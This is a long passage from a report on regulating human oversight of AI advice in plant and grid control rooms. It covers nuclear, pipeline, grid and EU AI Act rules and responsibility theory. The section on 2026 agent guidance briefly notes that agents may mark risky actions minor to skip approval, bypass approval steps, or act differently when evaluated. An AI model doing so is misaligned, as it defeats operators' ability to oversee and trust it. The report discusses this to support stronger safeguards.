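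These recommendations are voluntary, and the document states that they override no existing legal duty. It also notes that current AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards plants must already follow. After an accident, a lawyer could still cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful owner would have done.

### What the 2026 guidance on agents adds

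CISA (2026) announced further guidance from six agencies in five countries on 1 May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) mainly concerns agents built on language models in IT systems and refers readers to the 2025 principles for governance in OT. Its rules therefore apply to a control room mostly by analogy, but several address problems that the 2025 principles did not resolve.

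The most useful recommendation is that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. An agent that rates its own actions could rate opening a blowdown valve as minor and never request approval. The agencies also want companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval before an agent takes a high-impact one. By that test, moving a pressure setpoint by 0.02 bar might need no approval, since the software can move it back. Opening the blowdown valve would need approval because it releases hydrogen that can't be returned to the vessel.

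An approval can also become outdated. The agencies describe systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, which lets an intruder exploit an approval that no longer makes sense. They recommend checking permissions at every request. A human operator's approval would have the same weakness if she approved "pressure corrections" at the start of her shift and the approval still covered a valve she had since isolated for repair.

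The 2026 document is stricter than the 2025 one about where companies should use agents, limiting them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That is hard to reconcile with letting an agent run part of a chemical plant. In August, ASD's ACSC (2026) issued a notice repeating the limit for individuals, after an incident in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with its user's intention. The agency again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

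ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend testing whether an agent can bypass the human approval step. Most advice on oversight assumes that this step will work, so the test is valuable. Passing it is only limited evidence, though, because the agencies warn in the same document that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them, so that the evidence is protected. Even intact logs may be hard to use, because the agencies describe them as very large, often repetitive and loosely structured. An owner could record everything and still struggle to find the point at which somebody should have refused approval.

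### Nuclear plants: a named and licensed person

US nuclear rules tie authority to individuals more tightly than any other regime covered here. Under 10 CFR 50.54, which sets conditions for every reactor licence, a company may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, apart from supervised trainees and a few similar exceptions. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. Other equipment can change the power indirectly, for example by supplying cooler feedwater, and staff may operate it only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The company must keep a licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running.

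These rules don't forbid AI advice, because the licensed operator still moves the rods. They also don't rule out automatic control, which many reactors had long before machine learning. Under the consent rule, if software adjusted the feedwater by itself, the company would have to show that a licensed operator knew and agreed. The text doesn't specify whether the operator could agree once for a whole shift or would have to agree to each change.

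To get a licence, an operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, usually on a simulator of her own plant. The licence lasts six years, during which she takes an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep the licence active, she must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. A quiet shift spent watching automation counts as much as one spent controlling an upset, so meeting this requirement is better evidence of attendance than of skill. The standard retraining programme partly makes up for this by listing manoeuvres and emergencies that operators must practise, some every year and the rest every two years, and it lets them use a simulator. The programme is close to what Bainbridge recommended.

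Paragraph (x) of 50.54 also allows a company to depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. A senior operator on shift can give this approval without first calling a manager or the regulator.

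If an AI system recommends an action that stays within a reactor's technical specifications, but the senior operator sees that it would leave the core short of cooling, the law lets her reject the advice and depart from the specifications. The law doesn't give the software this power, because software cannot hold a senior operator's licence. The company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of the departure and file a written report later. The senior operator has the authority to decide and must account for her decision. Many operators in other industries don't have both set out in writing.

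The NRC can fine the company, suspend or revoke an individual's licence, and act against individuals for deliberate misconduct. A licence therefore protects an operator's authority but also lets the regulator punish her. People who say that automation turns operators into scapegoats would look closely at this power to punish.

Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for commercial reactors, changes who needs an individual licence. If a plant's safety depends on operators acting in an accident, the company still needs operators with individual NRC licences. If the plant can withstand its design accidents without human action, the company can use "generally licensed reactor operators", who don't apply to the NRC for personal licences. The company trains and examines them under a programme the NRC has approved. Companies can also justify their own staffing levels, whereas older rules set a minimum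 number.

The reasoning is that operators can be examined less heavily if the plant doesn't need them to step in to keep it safe during an accident. That is sensible for the accidents covered by the design analysis. It is less reassuring for unforeseen accidents, which these operators may have less practice handling than anyone else in the industry.

The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in October 2024 would also allow a reactor's output to follow outside demand if a licensed operator or an automatic control or protection system at the plant could immediately refuse an unsafe request. Under the older rules, a grid dispatcher can't raise and lower the output directly, because the dispatcher has no licence to do so. An automatic system is probably the better choice for changes that arrive every few seconds.

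### Pipelines and chemical plants: authority that the company defines

US pipeline rules regulate a company's procedures but let the company decide most of their content. Section 192.631 of title 49 covers gas pipelines, and section 195.446 covers hazardous-liquid pipelines in nearly the same words. Both call the company the "operator" and the person in the control room the "controller", but this report continues to use "operator" for the person.

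The company must define a pipeline controller's authority and responsibility to make decisions and act during normal operations, and the controller's role in abnormal conditions and emergencies. It must also define the roles and qualifications of anyone else who can direct or supersede the controller's technical actions, which few rules require so explicitly. The regulator added the second requirement in 2017, in the same rule that introduced team training in response to the 2010 pipeline rupture at Marshall, Michigan.

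The rules don't say how much authority an operator should have. A company could instruct its operators to follow an AI optimiser unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Documenting this clearly would meet much of the requirement, though the company would still have to show that operators could respond promptly and appropriately. An inspector could usefully learn from the manual that operators lack the power to refuse the AI's advice, but documenting that limit wouldn't give them the power.

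Other parts of the rules affect whether an operator has the time and accurate information she needs to refuse an AI recommendation. At least once a year, the company must review how much activity it directs to each operator, to make sure she has enough time to analyse and react to alarms. A stream of AI recommendations would add to that activity. When the company adds or moves field equipment, it must also check that the control-room display matches the equipment in the field. That check would catch a pressure reading attached to the wrong valve, but it might miss a sensor that drifts six months later.

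A pipeline controller in the United States doesn't need a federal licence. The company evaluates controllers under its own written qualification programme, and their training must include simulator or tabletop exercises in recognising abnormal conditions. The company must also record shift handovers and keep records that show compliance. If it departs from its control-room procedures, it must document that the departure was necessary for safe operation. The company normally bears the penalties for breaches.

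Even fewer rules name the operator at chemical plants such as the one in the reactor example. The US workplace safety regulator's process-safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to plants that hold large quantities of certain dangerous substances. It requires written procedures that assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. It also requires refresher training at least every three years and a review before changes to technology, equipment or procedures. The operator can therefore have clear authority to shut down the reactor but no clear authority to reject advice to make a smaller change, such as opening a valve by a fifth.

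### The North American grid

A grid operator holds a personal certificate but acts with her company's authority. NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for most of the North American grid, requires people in control-room jobs that matter for reliability to be certified. They earn the certificate by passing an examination and keep it through continuing education. A separate standard requires company-specific training, which for some companies includes emergency exercises on simulators.

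NERC's operating standards require a transmission operator, which NERC defines as a company, to keep its area reliable by its own actions or by issuing "operating instructions". NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of some part of the grid, which excludes a discussion of options. Under that definition, an AI recommendation isn't an operating instruction, however confidently it is worded, and nobody has a duty to follow it.

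A reliability coordinator oversees the power grid across a wide region and can instruct the companies in it. A company must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. This makes clear who can overrule whom, but it can also make bad advice binding. If a coordinator's operator accepts a faulty AI recommendation and issues it as an instruction, the recipients can refuse only on those grounds, and they may not know that software suggested it.

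NERC's standards require companies to give their operators authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of the monitoring and control tools they depend on. An engineer should not be able to take down an operator's displays during a storm without the operator's approval. Companies must also have a process for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments and reporting it to operators. An owner could apply the same idea to AI by showing the operator when the software is running with missing data.

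NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations addresses AI advice directly. It recommends that operators have the final input and warns that a human-in-the-loop arrangement can become one "in name only". The paper, which includes an industry survey, is not a standard, so NERC cannot fine a company for ignoring it. But it shows that NERC, which is responsible for grid reliability, has recognised a problem that its operator certificates don't solve.

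Companies have to fit AI into standards written for other equipment. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a gap in CIP-010, the NERC cyber security standard that requires utilities to control configuration changes. A vendor can update a model so that the operator sees different recommendations, and the utility may never open a change request. Ampyx Cyber isn't an authority on what NERC requires, but any regime that relies on approval at installation has this problem. An operator may have spent a year learning when to distrust a tool, and one update could make that knowledge out of date.

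In the United States, regulators can fine companies more than a million dollars a day for each violation of NERC's standards. NERC can also take away an individual operator's certificate. Evidence of the operator's decisions usually comes from control-room logs and recordings of spoken instructions. Unless the company also records the AI's advice, an auditor will hear the command but won't learn whether the AI suggested it.

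### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only binding regime here that mentions the power to disregard an AI system's output. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. For critical infrastructure, Annex III lists these as including AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act's term "safety component" covers only components that perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cyber security. Software that forecasts the next day's electricity demand for a trading desk probably doesn't qualify, but software that tells a grid operator which line to disconnect to prevent damage probably does. The maker of the grid software might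 argue that it only prepares a human decision. The Act exempts some preparatory tools from the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk, but the maker must document that judgement.

Chemical plants and oil pipelines aren't on the Annex III list. AI in such a plant may be high-risk for another reason, for example because it is a safety component of pressure equipment that an outside body must assess under EU product law. Two operators with nearly identical advisory systems could therefore have different protection because one runs a gas network and the other a chemical reactor.

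Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In proportion to the risk, the person in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally,
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants,
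- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- stop it in a safe state.

An operator can easily disregard the output of a purely advisory system by not opening the valve. The other items are harder. A provider can print a warning about automation bias on every screen and make operators aware of it, in a sense, without changing what they do. Reversal may also be physically impossible. The software can close the blowdown valve again but can't recover the released gas, so relying on reversal would be a poor design choice for that valve.

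Article 26 requires the deployer, the company using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This improves on a licence requirement by including authority, since a licensed operator can lack authority over the particular decision. It is weaker on competence, because the Act sets no examination or minimum number of shifts and leaves the company to decide what competence means.

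The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months and tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. The Act sets no penalty for an employee who approves bad advice, though national law or the employer might impose one.

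Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the supporting technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a European grid company in December 2026 has about a year before Articles 14 and 26 apply. The duties cover a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the starting date, which gives owners a reason to install systems before that date and avoid major changes afterwards.

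### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who decides | Qualification | Who can overrule | Records | Who faces sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 joint guidance | A person for safety decisions; the owner chooses whom | Training in AI and manual operation | The owner decides | AI inputs, outputs and times, under a separate AI identity | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| US nuclear plants | The licensed operator at the controls; a senior operator approves emergency departures | Personal NRC licence; under Part 53, a general licence at some plants | The senior operator directing the shift | Operating records; notice to the NRC within an hour of an emergency departure from technical specifications | The company, and the individual through the licence |
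| US pipelines | The operator, within authority that the company defines | The company's own programme | People whom the company's procedures identify | Shift handovers, compliance and necessary deviations | The company |
| US chemical plants under the process-safety standard | Qualified operators for emergency shutdown; otherwise the company chooses | Company training, with a refresher at least every three years | The company decides | Procedures, training and reviews of changes | The company |
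| North American grid | The certified operator, on the company's behalf | NERC certificate and company training | The reliability coordinator, with limited grounds for refusal | Logs and recordings of instructions | The company; the operator can lose her certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer for the use of the system; its assigned overseer can reject the output | Competence, training and authority, with no set examination | The deployer decides who can overrule the overseer | Automatic logs for at least six months | The provider or the deployer |

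The column on overruling is mostly about people overruling other people. Only the EU Act expressly requires that a person be able to override the AI. The older American regimes did not need this requirement because they rest on the assumption that a recommendation has no authority of its own. That assumption fails if a company instructs operators in its procedures to follow the software, or if a manager asks them to explain every rejection but never an approval.

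### Which rules require proof

Laws, licences and official guidance differ in how much evidence they require that an override works. An owner can show that an override exists with a drawing, a button or a paragraph in a manual, but showing that it works takes evidence that the command reaches the equipment in time and that a person will use it when the AI's advice is wrong.

US nuclear regulation has the most demanding requirements. Technical specifications typically require plants to test the manual reactor trip periodically, often at each refuelling, to confirm that the button shuts the reactor down. Control-room designs also go through human-factors review, which for new designs can include trials with operators in a simulator. Operator licensing tests in the simulator routinely include failed instruments, and an operator who trusts a false reading may fail the test. This comes close to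 testing whether operators would reject bad advice from software that read the same instrument. However, the rules don't require a test with an AI system, which, unlike a failed gauge, can produce fluent arguments for bad advice.

At least once a year, pipeline companies must test any backup supervisory control system and verify that their communication plan would let staff operate the pipeline safely by hand. For certain newer lines, where staff would have to close a valve manually after a rupture, drills must show that they can do it within 30 minutes. Grid companies must run their backup control arrangements for at least two continuous hours in an annual test. These tests show that people can manage without the usual tools, but they don't check whether operators question what those tools recommend on an ordinary day.

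The EU AI Act is less clear about how human oversight must be tested. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a means of override that allows effective oversight, and Article 9 requires testing to ensure that these systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Together, these articles require some evidence that oversight works. However, providers of critical-infrastructure systems listed in Annex III can assess their own compliance without an outside body, and the Act doesn't say that tests must use qualified operators, realistic time pressure or wrong recommendations. A provider could test the stop function with its own engineers, without time pressure, and argue that this was enough. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on the technical standards and the enforcing authorities.

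The chemical process-safety standard requires assigned responsibility, training and procedures, but it does not require anyone to show that an operator can reject software's advice. The 2025 guidance recommends thorough testing and fallback arrangements, and the 2026 guidance recommends testing whether agents can bypass approval. NERC recommends that operators have the final input. Owners are not required to follow any of these recommendations.

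No rule described here requires a company to give its operators a known number of wrong AI recommendations and report how many they reject. A plant with a simulator could do this fairly cheaply by adding bad advice to exercises it already runs. Regulators could then ask for the rejection rate, how long each operator took and what she checked. They would also need to know how often she rejected good advice, since an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

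## Theory: what a human decision-maker adds and can answer for

An operator's rejection rates for wrong advice and for right advice are enough to work out whether her review does any good, provided someone can quantify the harm from each kind of mistake. This calculation can't show how often real operators reject advice, so the rates and harms in the examples below are only illustrations. Theory also bears on how much blame an operator deserves when she approves something that turns out badly, which measurement alone won't settle.

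### When review pays

Suppose that the AI's advice is wrong with probability e. The operator rejects a share h of the wrong advice and a share f of the right advice. Following wrong advice costs C, and rejecting right advice costs D. If she replaces every wrong recommendation that she rejects with the right action, her review saves money when

e·h·C > (1 − e)·f·D

The left side is the average loss she prevents per recommendation, and the right side is the average loss she causes.

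Suppose the advice is wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05), and she rejects 40% of wrong advice (h = 0.4) and 10% of right advice (f = 0.1). Among 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and she catches 20 of them. But she also rejects 95 of the 950 that are right. Her review therefore raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 125 (the 30 she missed plus the 95 she added), and the error rate from 5% to 12.5%.

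Her review can still be worthwhile, because the mistakes she prevents may be much more expensive than the ones she adds. She prevents 20 mistakes and adds 95, so her review saves money only if C is more than 4.75 times D (95 ÷ 20). If a needless refusal costs $20,000 in lost production, following wrong advice has to cost more than $95,000.

This threshold rises as the AI improves. If the software's error rate falls to 1% and the operator behaves as before, C has to be nearly 25 times D. An owner could therefore keep the same approval step for years while the vendor improves the model, without noticing that the step now does more harm than good.

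The safety instrumented system also changes the calculation, because it often makes C the loss from a trip rather than from an explosion. Rejecting right advice can also cause a trip, and where both mistakes lead to the same trip, C equals D and this operator makes things worse. She helps most with hazards that the safety system doesn't cover, because nothing else limits the damage there.

The inequality favors the operator by assuming that she always finds the right action after rejecting the wrong one. If she finds it only half the time, and her own wrong choices also cost C, the threshold doubles to 9.5. The inequality also omits the time she spends checking all 1,000 recommendations. However, it omits the benefit of what she learns too, since an operator who traces one bad recommendation to a faulty sensor may prevent the next fifty.

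### Telling good advice from bad

A manager who sees that an operator catches only 40% of wrong advice may tell her to override the AI more often. Signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why this can backfire.

Imagine that each recommendation leaves the operator with some amount of doubt. Wrong advice produces more doubt on average than right advice, but the two ranges overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion is the amount of doubt at which she rejects. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases,

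d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the operator above, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03.

Encouragement changes only her criterion. If she lowers it until she catches 70% of wrong advice, she also rejects 31% of right advice, because she is no better at telling the two apart. An independent second pressure gauge could raise d′. The table compares the results, assuming the advice is still wrong 5% of the time.

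| Operator | d′ | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Errors after review | Review pays if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.03 | 40% | 10% | 12.5% | 4.75 × D |
| Readier to override | 1.03 | 70% | 31% | 31% | 8.3 × D |
| Slower to override | 1.03 | 20% | 3% | 7% | 2.9 × D |
| Has a second gauge | 3.0 | 75% | 1% | 2.2% | 0.25 × D |

Only the operator with the second gauge makes fewer errors than the software would make alone.

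There is a best criterion for any given sensitivity. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, which in the terms used here becomes

β = (1 − e)·D ÷ (e·C)

The operator should reject the advice when what she sees is at least β times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. If C is 4.75 times D, β is 4. The original operator rejects at a ratio of about 2.2, so she rejects too readily. If she moved to 4, she would become the slower operator in the table, and her review would go from breaking even to saving about 18 × D per 1,000 recommendations.

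If C is 50 times D, β drops to 0.38 and she should reject on slight suspicion. So willingness to reject does matter, and an operator who has an excellent second gauge but is too afraid to reject advice catches no errors. But someone who rejects without any information rejects right and wrong advice at the same rate. That is worthwhile only if C is more than 19 times D, and then rejecting everything would be better still.

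Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring AI as signal detection. They ask whether the person has the relevant information, can notice it, and interprets it correctly. Telling operators to speak up does little to help with any of these.

### How much of the outcome was hers

An operator can have the final say on paper and change almost nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of her causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that her choices produced. They distinguish it from her role, meaning the duties she has to answer for. When software only recommends and her action settles what happens, their measure is

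Resp = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Y is the recommendation and X is what the operator does. H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X) is 1 bit if she opens a valve half the time and keeps it shut half the time, and 0 if she always opens it. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her action that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. The expanded form of the measure is (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X), as given in the 2018 paper; the 2019 paper misprints it.

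Suppose that the AI recommends opening the blowdown valve half the time and keeping it shut the other half.

- **She always follows the advice.** Anyone who knows the recommendation knows what she will do, so H(X|Y) is 0 and her responsibility is 0.
- **She ignores the advice and decides by something unrelated to it.** The recommendation reveals nothing about her action, so her responsibility is 1.
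- **She follows the advice but departs from it at random one time in ten.** The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so her responsibility is 0.47.

If the operator clicks carelessly, at random, against the AI's recommendation one time in ten, Douer and Meyer's model assigns her almost half the responsibility. Her share rises to 0.80 if the AI recommends opening the valve only 5% of the time. These odd-looking results arise because the model assumes no noise inside the system, so it counts everything about the action that the software doesn't explain as the operator's contribution.

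Rejecting good advice at random counts in the causal sense. If an operator does this and the plant trips, she caused a trip that the software would have avoided. But nobody puts a person in a control room for this, since random departures raise the error rate from 5% to 14%. The operator with the second gauge cuts the error rate to 2.2% but departs from the advice less than 5% of the time and scores only about 0.27, so a regulator who set a minimum score would favor the careless operator.

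A similar problem affects an operator who never looks at the advice and relies on her own gauge. If she and the AI are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they agree on most decisions because both are usually right. She then scores about 0.45, although the advice had no influence on her. Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they mean to measure her unique contribution, and that the software alone would have produced most of the same actions. But the score is then a poor guide to how hard she thought.

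The measure is more useful as a warning. Douer and Meyer say that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. If the advice was sometimes wrong, a score near zero over many decisions is good evidence that the approval step changes very little. A high score should lead to a further check of h and f.

Their calculations also give a reason to expect low scores. They modelled a weapon system that classifies targets and a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate it is. Once the software's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, the person's share fell below 20%, because the rational choice was usually to follow the software. The share rose again if the person and the designers valued the possible mistakes very differently. By this reasoning, an operator who cares more about a hydrogen release than the vendor did would be right to depart from accurate advice fairly often.

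The model leaves out time, so human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs can get the same score even though they behave very differently when the operator is too busy to respond. The model also treats people and software as fixed, so a new operator or a software update requires a new calculation.

### Thirty seconds to approve a setpoint

Investigators start from one decision, and they can learn little about it from an average over hundreds. Suppose the software recommends raising the reactor's feed setpoint by a tenth to make more acetone. The recommendation expires after 30 seconds. The operator sees nothing odd on her screen and approves the change. But one of the condenser's two cooling pumps is out for repair, so the condenser can't handle the extra vapour, and the safety system trips the plant.

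The software had treated both pumps as running. The company that connected it to the plant's control system (the integrator) had linked it to the stopped pump's run command, which was still on, instead of to the signal showing whether the pump was turning. The vendor had seen the same mistake at another site and told nobody. The shift supervisor knew about the repair but forgot to mention it at handover. The owner's project team had chosen the 30-second limit. The pump's true status was on another screen, which takes about a minute to open and read. A monthly report lists how many recommendations each operator rejects.

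Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures for single events like this. One compares what a rational person would have believed from all the available information with what she would have believed from the software alone, and from her own observations alone. If d₁ is the distance from the software-only belief and d₂ the distance from the observation-only belief, the human share of the information is

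d₁ ÷ (d₁ + d₂)

The other measure scores how reasonable the action was. It equals e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of what she did and U* is the expected value of the best available choice, so the best choice scores 1.

In the paper's example, a warning system reports a problem, and such reports are right about 72% of the time. The person's own observation puts the probability of a problem at 1%, and the two combined give 8%. The person ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. The human share of the information is 79%, but the decision still scores 1 for reasonableness because ignoring the warning was clearly the better choice on the evidence available. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily forget that the decision was reasonable when it was made.

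In the setpoint case, the operator had no information of her own about the pump, so her share is 0. Whether she acted reasonably depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the advice is right 95% of the time, refusing good advice loses $500 of extra production, and approving bad advice causes a trip that costs $20,000. Approving unchecked advice then loses $1,000 on average (0.05 × $20,000), and refusing it loses $475 (0.95 × $500). On these figures, refusing was the better choice, even though nothing on her screen suggested a fault.

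The exact score is less trustworthy than this comparison because it depends on the unit of money. The difference is $525, so approving scores practically 0 if the analyst enters dollars but 0.59 in thousands of dollars, and an expert witness could choose the unit that suits the client.

The comparison is also awkward for the owner, because the same arithmetic applies to every such recommendation that the decision-maker can't check in 30 seconds. If she followed that arithmetic, she would refuse them all and the tool would be useless. The owner's design makes sense only if the project team expected her to approve advice without checking it.

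### The responsibility gap

People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does if that person could predict and control it. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so perhaps nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this worry the responsibility gap in 2004. Douer and Meyer use the term for a related difficulty, dividing causal responsibility between people and intelligent systems.

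The setpoint case shows little sign of a responsibility gap, because people made ordinary mistakes that they could have avoided. An engineer linked the software to the wrong signal, and a project team set a time limit too short for the check.

The argument is stronger if the signal was correct and the model recommended more feed anyway, because it had learned from two years of data in which both pumps always ran. The vendor couldn't have predicted that particular recommendation, but it could have found out that the data contained no pump outages and blocked the advice whenever a pump stopped. Even when nobody could have foreseen the kind of error, the owner still chose to run, with almost no review, software that makes unpredictable errors.

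Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can reply that taking a risk is a lesser fault than causing the damage, and that nobody is to blame for the rest. That seems right. The law can make a company pay for damage without proof that anyone was at fault, but this doesn't settle whether anyone is morally to blame. In control rooms, though, the part nobody is to blame for is probably small compared with the faults an investigator can trace to someone, such as bad wiring, missing tests and short deadlines. That part could grow as owners install models that keep learning in use.

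### The moral crumple zone

People may also find someone to blame too quickly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

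She draws the idea mainly from press coverage and official reports about accidents, including Three Mile Island. She observes that, under aircraft certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered to have malfunctioned. Similarly, in the setpoint case, the owner's software met its specification by displaying the recommendation for 30 seconds and waiting for approval. The log shows the operator's name beside a bad decision, but not the integrator's mistake or the meeting at which the project team chose the time limit.

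Elish doesn't think operators always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer while lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, when journalists and officials want an explanation before anyone has investigated thoroughly. As a precaution, owners could therefore avoid commenting on operator error in the first week after an accident.

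Her concept concerns how people perceive blame, and she leaves legal liability aside. It can't show how much blame an operator deserves. If the recommendation had stayed open for ten minutes and the operator had spent them on her phone, it would be fair to criticise her. Whether the wrong person has been blamed depends on how much control the operator had, so the argument needs an account of control.

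### What counts as control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates about autonomous weapons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two conditions for it that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

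The setpoint fails the tracking condition because the software couldn't respond to the stopped pump, which was a good reason not to raise the feed. The software did respond very well to the owner's wish for more acetone, so anyone who uses the condition has to decide in advance whose reasons count and which take priority. In a chemical plant, staying within the cooling capacity obviously comes before production.

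Tracing doesn't lead to the operator, because she didn't know how the software read the pump and had no time to find out. It leads more naturally to the integrator's engineer and the project team. On this account, an approval button isn't enough for control, nor is it strictly necessary, since an ordinary pressure controller can meet both conditions without anyone approving its moves.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set conditions for the person instead of the whole system. They count someone as effective at overseeing AI if and only if she has

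- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference,
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it,
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, and
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility. A person with bad intentions can be fully responsible yet useless as a safeguard.

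The operator had causal power. The reject button worked, and the feed would have stayed the same if she had done nothing. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can remove this power, for instance if an operator has only a split second to override. She probably had self-control, unless she was exhausted or the shift was so dull that nobody could have kept paying attention. Her intentions were somewhat in conflict, because the monthly report on rejections gave her a reason to approve. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness.

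She lacked epistemic access because she didn't know about the pump and couldn't do a one-minute check in 30 seconds. So by these conditions she was not effective, and she was not morally responsible for failing to prevent that particular error.

One good objection is that she knew she hadn't checked the recommendation and could have let it expire, which would have been the better choice given the costs above. She may therefore be responsible for approving it unchecked, even if she isn't responsible for its hidden fault. How serious that is depends on what her employer had taught her. If the training and the monthly report both presented approval as normal, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed them. If the procedure was to let unchecked advice expire and nobody penalised her for doing so, much more of it is hers.

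Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" power and knowledge vague because different jobs need different amounts. The break-even model can partly define sufficient knowledge. An operator knows enough to oversee a tool, at least in the financial sense, when her rejection rates satisfy the model's inequality for her plant's costs.

### Whether to name one person

Many owners and regulators want one named person to answer for each decision. They argue that someone who expects to explain an approval has a reason to check it first, and that if two people share the job, each may assume the other has checked. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to AI in hiring, they found this risk because two people were formally responsible for oversight and nobody had clearly divided that responsibility between them.

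The opposing view is that naming one person as the approver protects everyone else from blame. Designers can leave out a second gauge and managers can shorten the time limit, because investigators will look no further than the operator. Naming someone costs the owner nothing, and the owner can do it instead of making expensive changes.

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to judge between these views. They argue that control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do it, so risk falls when the same people have both. They define control as understanding a situation and being able to influence it in predictable ways. Things go wrong when someone has only one of the two, and people with control may pass accountability to people without it. This fits the setpoint case, where the operator was motivated to avoid a trip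 but lacked the information, and the project team could allow more time but would not have to explain the trip.

Their theory's propositions about organisations still need testing, but they cite earlier research in which accountability reduced biased judgement only among people who understood the bias. This suggests that holding operators accountable won't by itself make them notice bad advice.

Signal detection helps to explain why accountability could either improve or weaken an operator's oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain a decision may make people seek out more information, but that having to file a report after each override may make them avoid overriding. Seeking more information raises d′, the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong, while avoiding overrides shifts only the criterion, so the operator catches less wrong advice with the same ability.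 An owner who wants to raise d′ could ask operators to record what they checked for a random sample of both approvals and rejections, and give them time to do the checks.

Naming the operator as accountable makes sense if she can find out what she needs to know and can refuse without penalty. Otherwise, naming her does little to make the plant safer and exposes her to blame. The case for naming people also applies to everyone else who shaped the decision, including the person who had weeks to consider the 30-second limit before approving it.

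### Dividing responsibility among five parties

Several parties can be responsible for one bad setpoint. Sterz and colleagues say that the operator and the company using the system are both responsible if each had the necessary power, knowledge and self-control. A reasonable way to divide the responsibility is to ask what each party controlled and what it knew or should have found out.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
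|---|---|---|
| Operator | The approval | Approving advice that she knew she hadn't checked, if she was free to let it expire |
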